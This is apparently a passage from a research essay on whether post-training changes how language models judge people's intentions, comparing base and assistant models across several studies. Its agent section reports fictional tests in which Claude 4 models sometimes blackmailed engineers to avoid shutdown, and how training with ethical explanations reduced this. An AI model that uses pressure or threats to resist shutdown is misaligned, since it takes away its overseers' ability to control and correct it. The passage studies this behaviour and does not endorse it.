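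Post-training may therefore make some judgements of intent harsher, though not necessarily hostile, because Bill doesn't release the gadget in order to kill anyone. The assistants' higher ratings of intent may reflect disapproval of the act, just as Gemma's ratings of duty may partly reflect approval of whistleblowing.

The base models may have had the same problem with the rating scale as Gemma's base model. Raimondi and colleagues didn't test whether the base models could tell clear accidents from clearly deliberate harms. When they replaced the activations in one critical layer of an assistant with those of its base model, the Knobe effect disappeared. The replacement may have removed the bias, or it may have made the assistant worse at using the scale.

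Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used better controls but studied decisions instead of motives. They used 120 pairs of base models and assistants to predict 10,050 choices people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In games played only once, however, the assistant predicted better about four times as often as the base model did, and assistants also predicted better in the first round of the longer games.

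Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts models' predictions towards how people are supposed to behave. These predictions work fairly well until people start to retaliate or remember what happened before. The finding fits the third account, but it suggests that post-training can change what a model expects of people as well as its manner. The researchers measured correlations, which don't show whether the assistants expected too much goodwill. If they did, an assistant might judge a first missed lunch well but be too forgiving of the fifth.

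### What a better comparison needs

A fair comparison must separate the effects of training from those of the prompt. Shapira and colleagues tested base models and assistants in both plain text and chat format, and the base models still won about five to one when both received the same format. They also discarded pairs in which either model put less than 80 per cent of its probability on the permitted answers. A study of motives could do the same, and could also check that the base model can tell clearly accidental versions of each story from clearly intentional ones.

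This seems achievable, since base models may use the scale well enough for some stories. In an early check with one persona, Wu and Shi found that Gemma's base model rated a malicious Bauer 1.03 points higher than a protective one on the statements about intent to harm, close to the assistant's difference of 1.05. Where base models don't use the scale well, researchers could use the probabilities of "on purpose" and "by accident" instead of ratings, as with early checkpoints.

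The comparison should cover several families of models, since post-training affects them differently. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that post-training made Llama and Qwen models more willing to put a person's preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models follow those norms more. It would also help to test a model after each stage of post-training, which is possible with OLMo 3, to see when any charitable readings of motives appear.

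Researchers could then look for the parts of the model that produce the judgement. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) did this for agreement with users in Llama 3.1 8B. It compared attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, in the base model and the assistant. Seven of the ten most important heads in the earlier layers were the same in both, as were nine of the ten in the later layers. But the early heads' effect was more than twice as strong in the assistant. Post-training can amplify a tendency that a model learned from text, so researchers should also check whether it amplifies suspicion.

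### From conversation to work as an agent

Even if post-training makes an assistant charitable in conversation, the charity may not carry over when the model works as an agent, using tools such as email and file storage. Anthropic found a similar gap in its models' own conduct. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. When the models had to act with tools, they seem to have fallen back on what they had learned about AI in pretraining. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

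If a model is told in a chat that Priya deleted Dan's draft, it might say she probably made a mistake. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated their test as the beginning of a dramatic story, and in a thriller, people who delete files usually do it on purpose. A hostile prior could therefore reappear when the model acts as an agent, if post-training only taught it to be charitable in chat. If the base model was never hostile, the agent should remain charitable.

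How developers teach a model a behaviour affects how widely the model applies it. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples that resembled the test and in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3 per cent. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on their ethical dilemmas worked even better, although these conversations involved no tools and were quite unlike the test. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

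Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and gains from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. Charitable readings of people's motives might generalise in the same way if developers taught a model why an innocent explanation is often more likely, instead of only training it to give polite answers. But these experiments measured what Claude did, not how it judged anyone's motives. To test that, a researcher could present the facts about Dan's draft once as a chat question and once as a folder of emails and files for an agent to sort out, then compare the motives the model attributes to Priya. The researcher could also check whether the agent restores the draft, asks her about it or reports her to a manager.
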